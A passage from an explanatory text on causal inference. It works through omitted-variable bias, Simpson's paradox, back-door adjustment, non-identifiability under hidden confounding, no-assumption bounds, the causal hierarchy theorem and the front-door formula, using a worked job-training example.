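The sign of the bias is the product of the signs of these two numbers. Researchers often use this rule informally when they lack the data to calculate the bias, a practice that *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls "signing" the bias. A licence makes people more likely both to take the course and to find a job, so leaving it out of the analysis makes the course look more effective than it is.

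*Causal Inference* (2024), an epidemiology textbook, gives examples of bias in both directions. Physically fit people are more likely to become firefighters and less likely to die, so comparing firefighters with everyone else makes the job look safer than it is. Doctors prescribe aspirin to people with heart disease, who are also more likely to have a stroke, so comparing people who do and don't take aspirin makes the drug look worse than it is. When a linear model omits several common causes, their contributions to the bias add up, and contributions with opposite signs may partly cancel.

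A bias with the opposite sign to the effect can be large enough to give the association the wrong sign. Suppose the training course lowers the chance of a job by 0.1, so that P(Y = 1) = 0.3 − 0.1X + 0.4C, and everything else stays the same. Then 52 per cent of the people who took the course have a job, against 38 per cent of the others. The course seems to raise the chance of a job by 0.14, although it lowers it both for people with a licence and for people without one. Such a reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

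Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a similar case, in which 700 patients choose whether to take a drug.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% of 87 | 87% of 270 |
| Women | 73% of 263 | 69% of 80 |
| All | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

The drug is associated with a higher recovery rate among men and among women, but with a lower rate among all patients combined. Most of the people who took it were women, and women recovered less often whether they took it or not. Weighting each sex by its share of all 700 patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2 per cent with the drug and 78.2 per cent without it, so the drug raises the recovery rate by about 5 percentage points.

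In a linear model, the reversal in Simpson's paradox requires two paths between treatment and outcome, one for the effect and one for the bias. Peña (2020) proves that the paradox cannot occur in linear models whose graphs have at most one path between any two variables.

Splitting the data by a third variable can change a measure of association even when there is no bias to remove. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which the third variable, Z, is unrelated to the treatment and so cannot confound it. When Z = 1, the outcome's probability is 0.8 with treatment and 0.6 without it, and when Z = 0, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The difference is 0.2 at both levels of Z and overall. But the odds ratio, which divides the odds p / (1 − p) with treatment by the odds without it, is 2.67 at both levels and 2.25 overall. The overall figure correctly measures the effect on the population's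 odds, and it differs from 2.67 because odds ratios don't average the way differences do.

### Why a larger sample does not help

With 1,000 residents, the usual 95 per cent margin of error around the observed difference of 0.34 is about 0.06. With 100,000 residents, it is about 0.006. The larger study would estimate 0.34 more precisely but come no closer to 0.10, because the share of licence holders differs between the two groups in the town as a whole and a larger sample reproduces that difference.

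Yule, one of the first statisticians to describe such associations, called them "fictitious" and "illusory" in 1903. *Causal Inference* notes that they are real but do not measure the effect of the treatment. The textbook defines a systematic bias as one that would prevent researchers from calculating the effect even with an infinite sample. *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023) derives the bias from an omitted variable by letting the number of observations go to infinity, which removes the random error and leaves the bias.

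If the town had chosen participants by lottery, any difference in licences between the groups would have tended to shrink as the groups grew.

### Adjustment

If the town's records include licences, the formula for P(y | do(x)) can be applied directly. Half the residents have a licence, so the share with a job if everyone took the course is

0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.50

and the share if nobody took it is

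0.60 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.40

The difference is 0.10, the true effect. This procedure, called adjustment, compares treated and untreated people within each level of C, then averages the differences, weighting each level by its share of the whole population.

An equivalent method gives each person a weight. A resident with a licence had a 0.8 chance of taking the course, so each licence holder who took it counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 people. A resident without a licence had a 0.2 chance, so each one who took it counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 people. The 280 and 30 course-takers with jobs then stand for 350 + 150 = 500 people, which is again half of the 1,000 residents. These weights are based on the propensity score, which is the probability of treatment given the recorded variables.

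In a larger graph, an analyst needs a rule for which variables to adjust for. Pearl provided one in his 1995 paper, the back-door criterion. A set of variables Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

- no variable in Z is an effect of X;
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

If both conditions hold, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over all combinations of values of the variables in Z. This is the adjustment formula. In the training example, the only back-door path is X ← C → Y, and C blocks it. When a graph has no back-door path, as in a randomised trial, the empty set satisfies the criterion, and P(y | do(x)) is simply P(y | x).

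The direct causes of X always satisfy the criterion, but the analyst may not need them. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, socioeconomic status (S) affects both people's weight (W) and whether they take a drug, weight affects recovery, and the study did not record socioeconomic status. The back-door path is X ← S → W → Y, and weight blocks it. To see why adjusting for weight is enough, start from the adjustment formula with S:

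P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) × P(s)

Socioeconomic status affects recovery only through the drug and weight, and the drug does not affect weight. P(y | x, s) is therefore the average of P(y | x, w) over the weights of people with status s. Averaging this over all levels of status gives the average of P(y | x, w) over the weights of the whole population. This is the adjustment formula with W, and it has no term involving S.

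### Ignorability

Statisticians who use potential outcomes state the condition for adjustment without a graph. Among people with the same value of Z, the treatment a person received must be independent of that person's potential outcomes. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin named this condition "ignorability" in 1983. It is also called conditional exchangeability, no unmeasured confounding and, in economics, selection on observables.

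In the example, residents who took the course would have had jobs at a rate of 0.52 without it, against 0.28 for the others, so the treatment is not independent of Y(0) in the town as a whole. Among licence holders, the rate without the course is 0.6 for both groups, and among people without a licence it is 0.2 for both. The treatment is therefore independent of Y(0) once licence status, C, is taken into account.

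Didelez (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, derives the adjustment formula from this assumption in three steps. The first splits the probability of a potential outcome by the levels of Z:

P(Y(x) = y) = Σ P(Y(x) = y | z) × P(z)

By ignorability, people who received treatment x have the same distribution of potential outcomes as everyone else with the same z, so P(Y(x) = y | z) equals P(Y(x) = y | x, z). The consistency assumption says that a person who received treatment x has Y = Y(x). This probability therefore equals P(y | x, z), which gives the adjustment formula again.

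Ignorability follows from the graph because, in a structural model of the example, X and Y(0) each depend only on C and their own private term. Once C is fixed, nothing connects X to Y(0). More generally, if a set satisfies the back-door criterion, ignorability holds in every model with that graph. Pearl argues that this replaces a difficult judgement about unobserved potential outcomes with a check on a diagram. Ignorability can also hold in some models where the criterion fails. In the earlier example, where a hidden number affects treatment and outcome through two independent features, ignorability holds without adjustment even though the graph has an open back-door path.

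### What adjustment requires

The first requirement is to block every back-door path. If ambition also led people to take the course and to find jobs, adjusting for licences alone would not remove the bias from ambition. Researchers usually can't tell from the data whether such a path remains open, so Greenland and colleagues conclude that causal claims from observational studies almost always depend on judgements about what may be missing.

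The second requirement is to leave effects of the treatment out of the set. If the course helps people find jobs only by giving them a certificate, it makes no difference among people who all have a certificate, or among people who all lack one. An analyst who adjusted for the certificate would therefore find no effect, even though the course works. Adjusting for a rough indicator of having a certificate would hide part of the effect. Adjusting for an effect of the outcome also biases the estimate. In Pearl's linear model with variances of 1, a treatment with an effect of 0.5 appears to have an effect of only 0.21 if the analyst adjusts for a consequence of the outcome that has a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome.

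This requirement explains why a table alone cannot settle a case of Simpson's paradox. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell contrast the drug example, which splits patients by sex, with one that splits them by blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug can't change a patient's sex but does change blood pressure, so the correct comparison is within each sex in the first case and among all patients in the second.

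Finally, there must be both treated and untreated cases for every combination of values of the variables in the set. If every licence holder took the course, nobody could estimate from the records how often licence holders find jobs without it. This becomes a practical problem when the set is large. Twenty yes-or-no variables divide a population into more than a million groups, and most of them would lack treated people, untreated people, or both.

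Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that it is enough to compare people with the same propensity score, which reduces many variables to one number. But analysts must usually estimate the score with a statistical model, which is hard to check when data are sparse. They more often use a regression that assumes a particular form for the relationship between the outcome and the other variables. Greenland and colleagues note that no approach can solve the problem completely, because sample size limits both how many variables an analyst can adjust for and how well the model can be tested.

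### Observed and hidden common causes compared

Suppose the town never recorded who has a driving licence. The records then show only that 310 of the 500 people who took the course have a job, as do 140 of the 500 who did not take it. The observed difference is still 0.34 and the bias is still 0.24.

A common cause biases the unadjusted estimate by the same amount whether or not it is observed, but the analyst can calculate the bias from the data and remove it only if the common cause is observed. Without the column for C, the analyst cannot calculate P(y | x, c) or P(c), and other models fit the remaining data equally well. In one of these models, the course raises the chance of a job by 0.34 and there is no common cause.

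Jung and colleagues built a benchmark around this contrast for software that estimates causal effects. They generate each artificial population once, then give the software one version of the data that includes the common cause and another that leaves it out. The people, their treatments, their outcomes and the true effects are the same in both versions.

### Common causes measured with error

A recorded common cause may contain errors, as with the faulty pressure gauge in the previous section. Suppose that the town's record of driving licences is wrong for one resident in ten, at random. Among people recorded as having a licence, 97 per cent of those who took the course really have one, compared with 69 per cent of those who did not. Among people recorded as having no licence, the figures are 31 per cent and 3 per cent. At both levels of the record, the share of licence holders still differs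 by 0.28 between the two groups. Adjusting for the record therefore leaves a bias of 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11, which is almost half of the original bias, and gives an estimated effect of 0.21.

Pearl's 2013 paper has a general formula for the linear case. If the common cause has an effect β on the treatment and γ on the outcome, and the record has a correlation of δ with the true value, the bias that remains after adjusting for the record is

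βγ × (1 − δ²) / (1 − β²δ²)

in variables with variance 1. A perfect record has δ = 1 and leaves no bias, while a worthless one has δ = 0 and leaves all of it. Because licences and the course are each split evenly in the example, the formula also gives the exact answer there, with βγ = 0.24, β = 0.6 and δ equal to 1 minus twice the error rate.

| Records that are wrong | Remaining bias | Estimated effect |
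|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Researchers also use recorded variables as stand-ins for a common cause that they cannot measure. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) discusses using the number of schools to represent state capacity. In its linear model, the remaining bias depends on the variance of the part of state capacity that the recorded variables do not explain. Little bias remains if the number of schools captures most of the variation in state capacity, but more may remain if the errors in this stand-in are related to the outcome, which in the example is protests. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the analysis of omitted-variable bias to models that are not fully linear, and similarly finds less room for bias when the recorded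 variables explain more of the variation in the outcome.

In the licence example, the remaining bias has the same sign as the original bias, but the sign may differ when the stand-in also affects the treatment directly. For a linear model, *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) shows that the sign then also depends on how strong this direct effect is compared with the accuracy of the stand-in.

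Pearl notes that if a separate pilot study provides an estimate of δ, and so shows how accurate the record is, an analyst can calculate the causal effect even though nobody recorded the common cause itself for the main study's participants.

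## Why data cannot fix a causal effect when a common cause is hidden

A pilot study on the accuracy of licence records adds information from outside the town's main dataset. If the town has no such information and never recorded licences, it cannot determine the effect of the training course from its records, however many residents they cover. Proving this requires an exact definition of what it means for data to determine an effect.

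### Identification

*Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (Tian, 2012) defines the causal effect of X on Y as identified if P(y | do(x)) is the same in any two models that have the same graph and the same distribution over the observed variables, with a positive probability for every combination of values. Anyone who knows the graph and the distribution can then work out the effect without knowing the functions or the exogenous terms. For example, when the back-door criterion holds, the adjustment formula gives the same effect in both models.

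Pearl's 1995 paper explains that if an effect is identified, a large enough random sample will give an estimate as close to the true value as researchers like. To prove that an effect is not identified, it is enough to find two models that fit the graph and give the same distribution of the observed variables but different values for the effect.

Shpitser and Pearl define identifiability more generally, as a relation between the quantity someone wants to know, the information available and the assumptions. Changing any of these can change whether the quantity is identified. The effect of the training course is identified if the records include licences and the graph has no other common cause. If the licence column is missing, the effect is no longer identified, even though its size has not changed.

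### Three models of the same records

Without the licence column, the records show that half the residents took the course, and that 62 per cent of them have a job, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The graph, called the bow graph after its shape, has an arrow from the course to jobs (X → Y) and a bidirected edge between them (X ↔ Y). At least three models fit both the graph and the records.

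In the unconfounded model, residents toss a coin to decide whether to take the course. The chance of a job is 0.62 for those who take it and 0.28 for the others, so the course raises that chance by 0.34.

The licence model is the one that produced these job rates in the first place, and the effect in it is 0.10.

In the no-effect model, half the residents are ambitious. An ambitious resident takes the course with probability 0.9 and has a job with probability 0.6625, with or without the course. For a resident who is not ambitious, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2375. Half the residents take the course. Of those who take it, 90 per cent are ambitious, so their job rate is 0.9 × 0.6625 + 0.1 × 0.2375 = 0.62. Of those who don't, 10 per cent are ambitious, so their job rate is 0.1 × 0.6625 + 0.9 × 0.2375 = 0.28.

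| Model | Job rate if everyone takes the course | Job rate if nobody does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Licence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No-effect | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

An edge allows an influence but doesn't require one, so both models fit the graph even though the unconfounded model doesn't use the bidirected edge and the no-effect model doesn't use the arrow. Even if we require both edges to have an influence, there are models with effects of 0.33 and 0.01 that fit the records just as well.

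Counting the unknowns shows where the freedom comes from. If the hidden confounder U has two values, the probabilities of the records are

P(x, y) = Σ P(u) × P(x | u) × P(y | x, u)

and the causal effect depends on

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u) × P(y | x, u)

where both sums run over the values of U. The model has seven unknown numbers: one for P(u), two for P(x | u) and four for P(y | x, u). The town's records supply three, because the four shares of residents must add up to one. With the licence column, they would supply all seven. Counting is not a proof, since the data might fix the effect without fixing every number in the model. This does happen in some graphs with hidden confounders, but not in the bow graph.

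Assuming that the relationships are linear doesn't help either. Suppose Y = aX + F, where F may be correlated with X. For any value of a, including zero, we can define F as Y − aX, and the equation then reproduces the data exactly. In his account of the bow graph, Pearl notes that one can always attribute any portion of the observed dependence to the hidden confounder.

### The parity proof

The models of the training course show that the bow graph does not identify the effect, because one particular set of records is compatible with different effects. Shpitser and Pearl prove this with a simpler pair of models. In both models, U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X = U. In the first model, Y is the "exclusive or", or parity, of X and U, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. In the second model, Y is always 0.

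When nobody intervenes, X always equals U, so Y is always 0 in the first model too. X is 0 half the time and 1 half the time in both models, so they produce the same data. If we set X to 1 by intervention, U is still a fair coin in the first model, so it differs from X half the time and Y = 1 with probability 0.5. In the second model, Y = 1 with probability 0. P(y | do(x)) therefore differs between the two models.

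In the first model, Y = 1 also has probability 0.5 if X is set to 0, so X has no effect on the average outcome in either model, even though the results of each intervention differ between the models. Changing the first model to Y = X × (1 − U) leaves the records the same, but setting X to 1 now gives Y = 1 half the time and setting it to 0 never does. The effect is then 0.5 in the first model and zero in the second.

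These models don't quite meet the definition of identification, because the combinations with Y = 1 have probability zero in the records. Shpitser and Pearl fix this by adding a second coin to both models, independent of the first. It sets Y to 1 half the time and leaves the original function in place the other half. All four combinations of X and Y now have probability 0.25 in both models, but setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.75 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

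### What the data still rule out

The town's records rule out some effects. The epidemiologist James Robins in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski in 1990 worked out the limits that such data place on an effect without any assumption about confounding. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) associates the general approach, called partial identification, with Manski, and lists Robins and an earlier paper by Edward Leamer as antecedents.

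*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives the limits by splitting the population by treatment. Of the town's 1,000 residents, 500 took the course, and 310 of those 500 have a job. If the other 500 had also taken it, anywhere from none to all of them might have had a job, so the job rate if everyone had taken the course lies between 0.31 and 0.81. Of the 500 who did not take the course, 140 have a job. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 who took it might have had a job without it, so the job rate if nobody had taken it lies between 0.14 and 0.64. The effect of the course therefore lies between 0.31 − 0.64 = −0.33 and 0.81 − 0.14 = 0.67.

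Any value in this range can be the true one. Let a be the share of people without the course who would have had a job with it, and b the share of people with the course who would have had a job without it. The effect is then

0.31 + 0.5a − (0.14 + 0.5b) = 0.17 + 0.5 × (a − b)

To build a model for any choice of a and b, we can let the exogenous term U record three facts about each resident: whether they will take the course, whether they will have a job if they take it, and whether they will have one if they don't. The first fact determines X, and whichever of the other two applies determines Y. The bow graph allows any joint distribution of the three facts.

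| Model | a | b | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible effect | 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| No-effect | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Licence | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Unconfounded | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Highest possible effect | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

For any treatment and outcome with two values, the limits simplify to

−[P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1)] and P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0)

In the example, 33 per cent of residents either took the course and have no job, or skipped it and have one. The other 67 per cent either took the course and have a job, or skipped it and have none. These two shares always add up to one, so the interval has a width of one. Its lower limit is never above zero and its upper limit is never below zero, so it always includes zero, as *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes. Data on treatments and outcomes alone can therefore never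 prove that a treatment has an effect, however strong the association.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) gives two names for these limits, "no assumptions" bounds and "worst case" bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that an effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1 before anyone sees the data, so the data halve the range. For outcomes on other scales, the interval is as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. If the outcome were earnings between 0 and 50,000 dollars a year, the interval would be 50,000 dollars wide, and if earnings had no upper limit, the interval would have no upper limit either.

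Narrower limits require further assumptions. For example, assuming that the course harms nobody's chances gives an interval from 0 to 0.67, but the lower limit then comes entirely from the assumption. Later work also narrows the interval with instruments, which are variables that influence only the treatment.

### Objections

The argument that the records can't determine the effect of the course has four premises:

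1. From records of courses and jobs alone, an analyst can learn the joint distribution of X and Y and nothing else about the model.
2. The three models give X and Y the same joint distribution.
3. All three models fit the assumed graph.
4. The effect of the course differs between the models.

So the records and the graph together don't determine the effect. The last premise is simple arithmetic, but one can try to get around any of the others, or the conclusion.

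Collecting more data cannot show which of the three models is right, because any set of records, of any size, is equally probable under all of them. More records make the limits more precise, but the interval between them remains one unit wide. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures a similar gap in bits, which even infinite observational data do not close. In the family of models it constructs, a description of fixed length can be enough to answer all observational questions, while answering questions about interventions requires a number of bits that grows with the square of the models' size.

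A more flexible estimator has the same problem. Modern machine learning can estimate P(y | x) accurately when there are many variables and complicated relationships, but this doesn't help in the example, where P(y | x) is already known exactly. When Jung and colleagues hid the common cause in their benchmark, which includes neural networks pre-trained on simulated causal problems, the errors of most models rose sharply. Flexible methods were still useful for estimating the ends of the interval. The most accurate estimates used TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables.

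Recording more variables helps if they block the back-door paths, but the analyst has to assume that they do. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates the no-assumption limits separately for each combination of recorded patient characteristics, and the interval still has a width of one for every combination.

The same happens in the training example even if the town records licences. Without any assumption about other common causes, the effect lies between −0.36 and 0.64 for licence holders and between −0.30 and 0.70 for the other residents. Since half the residents have a licence, the average of the two intervals runs from −0.33 to 0.67, as before. The licence data narrow this interval to 0.10 only if we assume that licences are the only common cause.

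### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian analyst might accept all four premises and still estimate the effect. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each possible model and updates it in proportion to how well that model predicted the data. The result, called the posterior, exists whether or not the effect is identified.

The influence of the prior normally fades as data accumulate. Two analysts who start with different views about the job rate among people who took the course will both end up very close to 0.62. But the three models predict the records equally well, so an analyst who starts out thinking the licence model is twice as likely as the no-effect model will still think so after seeing the records of a million residents.

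Suppose the analyst knows nothing about a and b, and gives every pair of values between 0 and 1 the same prior probability, whatever the records show. With unlimited data, her best estimate of the effect is 0.17, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between −0.22 and 0.56 and a 22 per cent probability that the course does harm. More records of the same kind will not change these numbers. A colleague who is certain there is no confounding sets a = 0.62 and b = 0.28 and gets an effect of 0.34 from the same records.

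For both analysts, the data rule out any effect outside the interval from −0.33 to 0.67. If a prior links a and b to the observed job rates, as the colleague's does, new data will also move the estimate, but they never test the link. Jung and colleagues therefore call the output of some of the pre-trained networks "prior-dependent" predictions. Such a prediction may be useful if the prior comes from earlier trials or detailed knowledge of how people choose courses. Those sources then provide the evidence about where the effect lies within the interval.

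### Doubting the graph

The argument also assumes that the graph all three models fit is correct. If nothing confounds the course and jobs, the bidirected edge should be removed, and the effect is identified as 0.34. But the records can't justify removing the edge, because they fit the no-effect model just as well. Pearl acknowledges that observational studies usually can't test the causal assumptions in a graph, and considers this the basic limitation of his method. An experiment could test them.

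The graph may also be missing edges. Pearl shows that, when the functions are unrestricted, adding an edge can prevent identification but never make it possible, because it removes assumptions.

Without a causal graph, data can leave an effect undetermined even when there is no hidden confounder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with three binary variables. In one model, X is a fair coin, Z copies X and Y copies Z, with occasional errors in each copy. In the other, Y is the fair coin, Z copies Y and X copies Z. If each copy is wrong one time in ten, the three variables have the same joint distribution in both models. But setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, where X has no effect on Y.

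### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of gap. They divide questions about a causal model into three layers, which Pearl has compared to the rungs of a ladder:

- Questions about observation, such as how likely a job is for someone who took the course.
- Questions about intervention, such as how likely a job would be if everyone took it.
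- Questions about counterfactuals, such as whether a particular person who took the course and found a job would have found one without it.

For a given model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every model with the same observed variables that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If the layer of interventions collapsed to the layer of observations, observational data would be enough to answer every question about interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all models would show a collapse with probability zero.

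The first two layers never collapse, meaning that observations never settle every question about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues show this by building, for any given model, a rival that produces the same observations but different results under intervention. If the original model has some dependence between its variables, the rival makes every observed variable depend only on a single shared exogenous term, so that no variable affects any other. The no-effect model of the training course is an example. If the variables in the original model are all independent, the rival contains an effect that doesn't show up in the observations.

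In the theorem, the analyst assumes nothing about the graph, so the rivals may have any graph, and they exist even if the true system has no hidden confounder. In the parity proof, the analyst knows that the bow graph is correct and still can't calculate the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible. Their theorem shows that it requires added assumptions, and they quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's maxim, "no causes in, no causes out".

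Experiments don't always determine the answers to counterfactual questions either. Suppose that in a trial, half the patients who take a drug die, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. These possibilities give opposite answers about whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from observations and experiments, even with every conceivable experiment. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests has a limited risk of accepting it when it is false and is certain to accept it in the long run when it is true. The result holds even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

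*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers models that agree on all the recorded data but differ about the effects of interventions, and quantifies how much information beyond observation is needed to resolve the difference.

### Unidentified, biased and without effect

Whether an effect is identified is a separate question from whether an estimate of it is biased. Bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, so it depends on which model is correct. The observed difference of 0.34 has no bias in the unconfounded model, a bias of 0.24 in the licence model and a bias of 0.34 in the no-effect model. An analyst who reports 0.34 may therefore be exactly right, but cannot tell from the records. An estimate can also be biased when the effect is identified. If the town records licences and they are the only common cause, for example,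 the unadjusted difference is still biased.

A treatment may have an effect even when the data cannot identify it. The no-assumption interval includes zero for every treatment, even those that work very well, so an interval that includes zero is not evidence that a treatment fails. By contrast, if a large randomised trial gives a narrow confidence interval that includes zero, that is evidence that the effect is small.

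Even a complete lack of association does not show that a treatment has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model with two fair coins in which patients receive a treatment only if the coins match. Patients recover if the first coin is heads, or if the first is tails, the second is heads and they receive the treatment. The second case never appears in the records, because patients whose coins differ are not treated. The records therefore show a recovery rate of 50 per cent with and without the treatment. If doctors treated everyone, 75 per cent would recover.

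## Which hidden common causes block identification

In the bow graph, a hidden confounder affects both a treatment and an outcome that the treatment may also affect directly, and this blocks identification of the treatment's effect. Hidden common causes in other positions often don't block identification. In some graphs, an analyst can calculate an effect exactly even though the treatment and the outcome share a hidden confounder.

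### Hidden causes behind a measured variable

Adjustment works despite a hidden common cause if a measured variable blocks its path. In the earlier example of a drug and recovery, adjusting for people's weight was enough, because their unrecorded socioeconomic status affected recovery only through weight and the drug.

The hidden cause can also affect both the measured variable and the outcome. In the training example, suppose that unrecorded ambition leads people to get a licence and helps them find a job but does not affect whether they take the course. The graph then has the edge C ↔ Y. The effect of a licence on jobs is not identified, because the licence and jobs form a bow. But C is not a collider on the back-door path from the course, X ← C ↔ Y, so adjusting for licences blocks that path. Pearl notes that an effect can be identified in this way even when the effect of another direct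 cause of the outcome cannot.

### The front-door formula

An effect can be identified even when no measured variable blocks the back-door path. Pearl's example is smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y), with an unobserved gene (U) that causes both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Researchers measure tar deposits in the lungs (Z) and assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar. The graph is X → Z → Y with the edge X ↔ Y.

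For an invented population, let half the people carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Tar builds up in 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers. The probability of cancer, much higher than in reality to keep the arithmetic simple, is

P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.2Z + 0.4U

The expected numbers among 1,000 people are as follows.

| Smokes (X) | Tar (Z) | People | With cancer | Share with cancer |
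|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 324 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 24 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 126 | 0.28 |

Cancer occurs in 70 per cent of smokers and 30 per cent of non-smokers, a difference of 0.40. Smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8, and tar raises the probability of cancer by 0.2, so smoking raises the probability of cancer by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gene accounts for the remaining 0.24.

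Using the tar measurements, an analyst can find the effect of smoking in two stages, first from smoking to tar and then from tar to the outcome. Without those measurements, this would be a bow graph, and the records would be consistent with any effect from −0.30 to 0.70.

The only back-door path from smoking to tar is X ← U → Y ← Z, and the collider Y blocks it. P(Z = 1 | do(x)) therefore equals the observed P(Z = 1 | x), which is 0.9 for smoking and 0.1 for not smoking.

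The back-door path from tar to cancer is Z ← X ← U → Y, and smoking blocks it. Adjusting for smoking, which half the people do, gives the probability of cancer if everyone had tar:

0.72 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.60

If nobody had tar, it would be

0.52 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.40

Smoking affects cancer only through tar, so combining the two stages gives a cancer probability of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58 if everyone smoked and 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42 if nobody did. The difference, 0.16, is the true effect, and the calculation does not use the gene.

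In general, the front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

where the outer sum runs over the values of Z and the inner one over all values x′ of the treatment, whatever value x the intervention sets. Pearl also derives it by algebra. If U were known, the effect would be

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | x) Σ P(y | z, u) × P(u)

with the inner sum over the values of U. To remove U, write P(u) as the average of P(u | x′) over the levels of smoking. Tar depends only on smoking, so P(u | x′) equals P(u | x′, z), and cancer depends only on tar and the gene, so P(y | z, u) equals P(y | x′, z, u). Summing over u then gives P(y | x′, z), and the formula follows.

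Pearl states three conditions under which the formula is correct for a set of measured variables Z:

- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
- No back-door path from X to Z is open.
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

These conditions are known as the front-door criterion. As with adjustment, the analyst also needs people in every cell of the table. If all smokers and no non-smokers had tar, nobody could tell from the records what tar does without smoking, and the formula would be undefined. The estimate depends heavily on the 50 smokers without tar and the 50 non-smokers with it, so a real study with many participants could still produce a very imprecise estimate.

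The front-door formula is consistent with the rule against adjusting for effects of the treatment because it uses tar as the outcome in one stage and as the treatment in the other. Adjusting for tar by comparing smokers with non-smokers at the same level of tar gives a difference of 0.24, which is entirely due to the gene.

### Two ways to break it

A hidden cause of both tar and cancer leaves the first stage of the calculation valid but invalidates the second. Suppose that one person in ten has lungs that clear so badly that tar builds up whether or not they smoke, and one in ten has lungs that clear so well that it never does. Everyone else has tar exactly when they smoke. Half the people carry the gene, and carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1. Among people with ordinary lungs, carriers get cancer with probability 0.75 and others with probability 0.25. Tar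 itself has no effect on cancer, but bad clearance raises the probability of cancer by 0.18 and good clearance lowers it by 0.18.

This population produces the same table. Among smokers with tar, for example, 90 per cent carry the gene and one in nine has bad clearance, so their cancer rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.18 / 9 = 0.72. The front-door formula gives 0.16 again, but smoking now has no effect on cancer. Both populations fit the graph with the added edge Z ↔ Y, so no formula that uses only the table can give the correct effect for both.

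The front-door formula also fails when there is a direct arrow from smoking to cancer, as there would be if smoke also did damage that didn't involve tar. Suppose that the gene has no influence and the probability of cancer is 0.28 + 0.24X + 0.2Z. The table is again the same, and the formula still gives 0.16. But the effect of smoking is now 0.40, with 0.16 through tar and 0.24 through the direct arrow. With a direct arrow in the graph, we cannot tell from the records how much of that 0.24 is due to smoking and how much to the gene.

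Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, prove that only one of Pearl's three conditions is necessary: Z must intercept every directed path from treatment to outcome. If a path bypasses Z, there is a model in which only that path carries any influence, and the front-door formula then gives the overall probability of the outcome for every treatment, as if the treatment had no effect. The other two conditions can fail in some graphs where the formula is still correct. Wu and Robeva give weaker sufficient conditions, but the exact criterion for when the formula holds remains open.

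Researchers have used the front-door criterion in medicine. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes a study of mobile stroke units, which are ambulances equipped to treat strokes on the spot. Nobody had measured how crews decided whether to wait for such a unit, so the study used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator, the variable that carries the effect. This requires that the units help only by speeding up treatment, and that nothing unmeasured, such as unclear symptoms, both delays treatment and worsens recovery. Another study estimated the effect of chronic pain on mortality through opioid prescriptions, but chronic pain may well shorten lives in other ways, such as by making people less active. The same paper cites work from 2020 showing that, under a different assumption, the formula still measures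 the part of the effect that runs through the mediator, like the 0.16 above.

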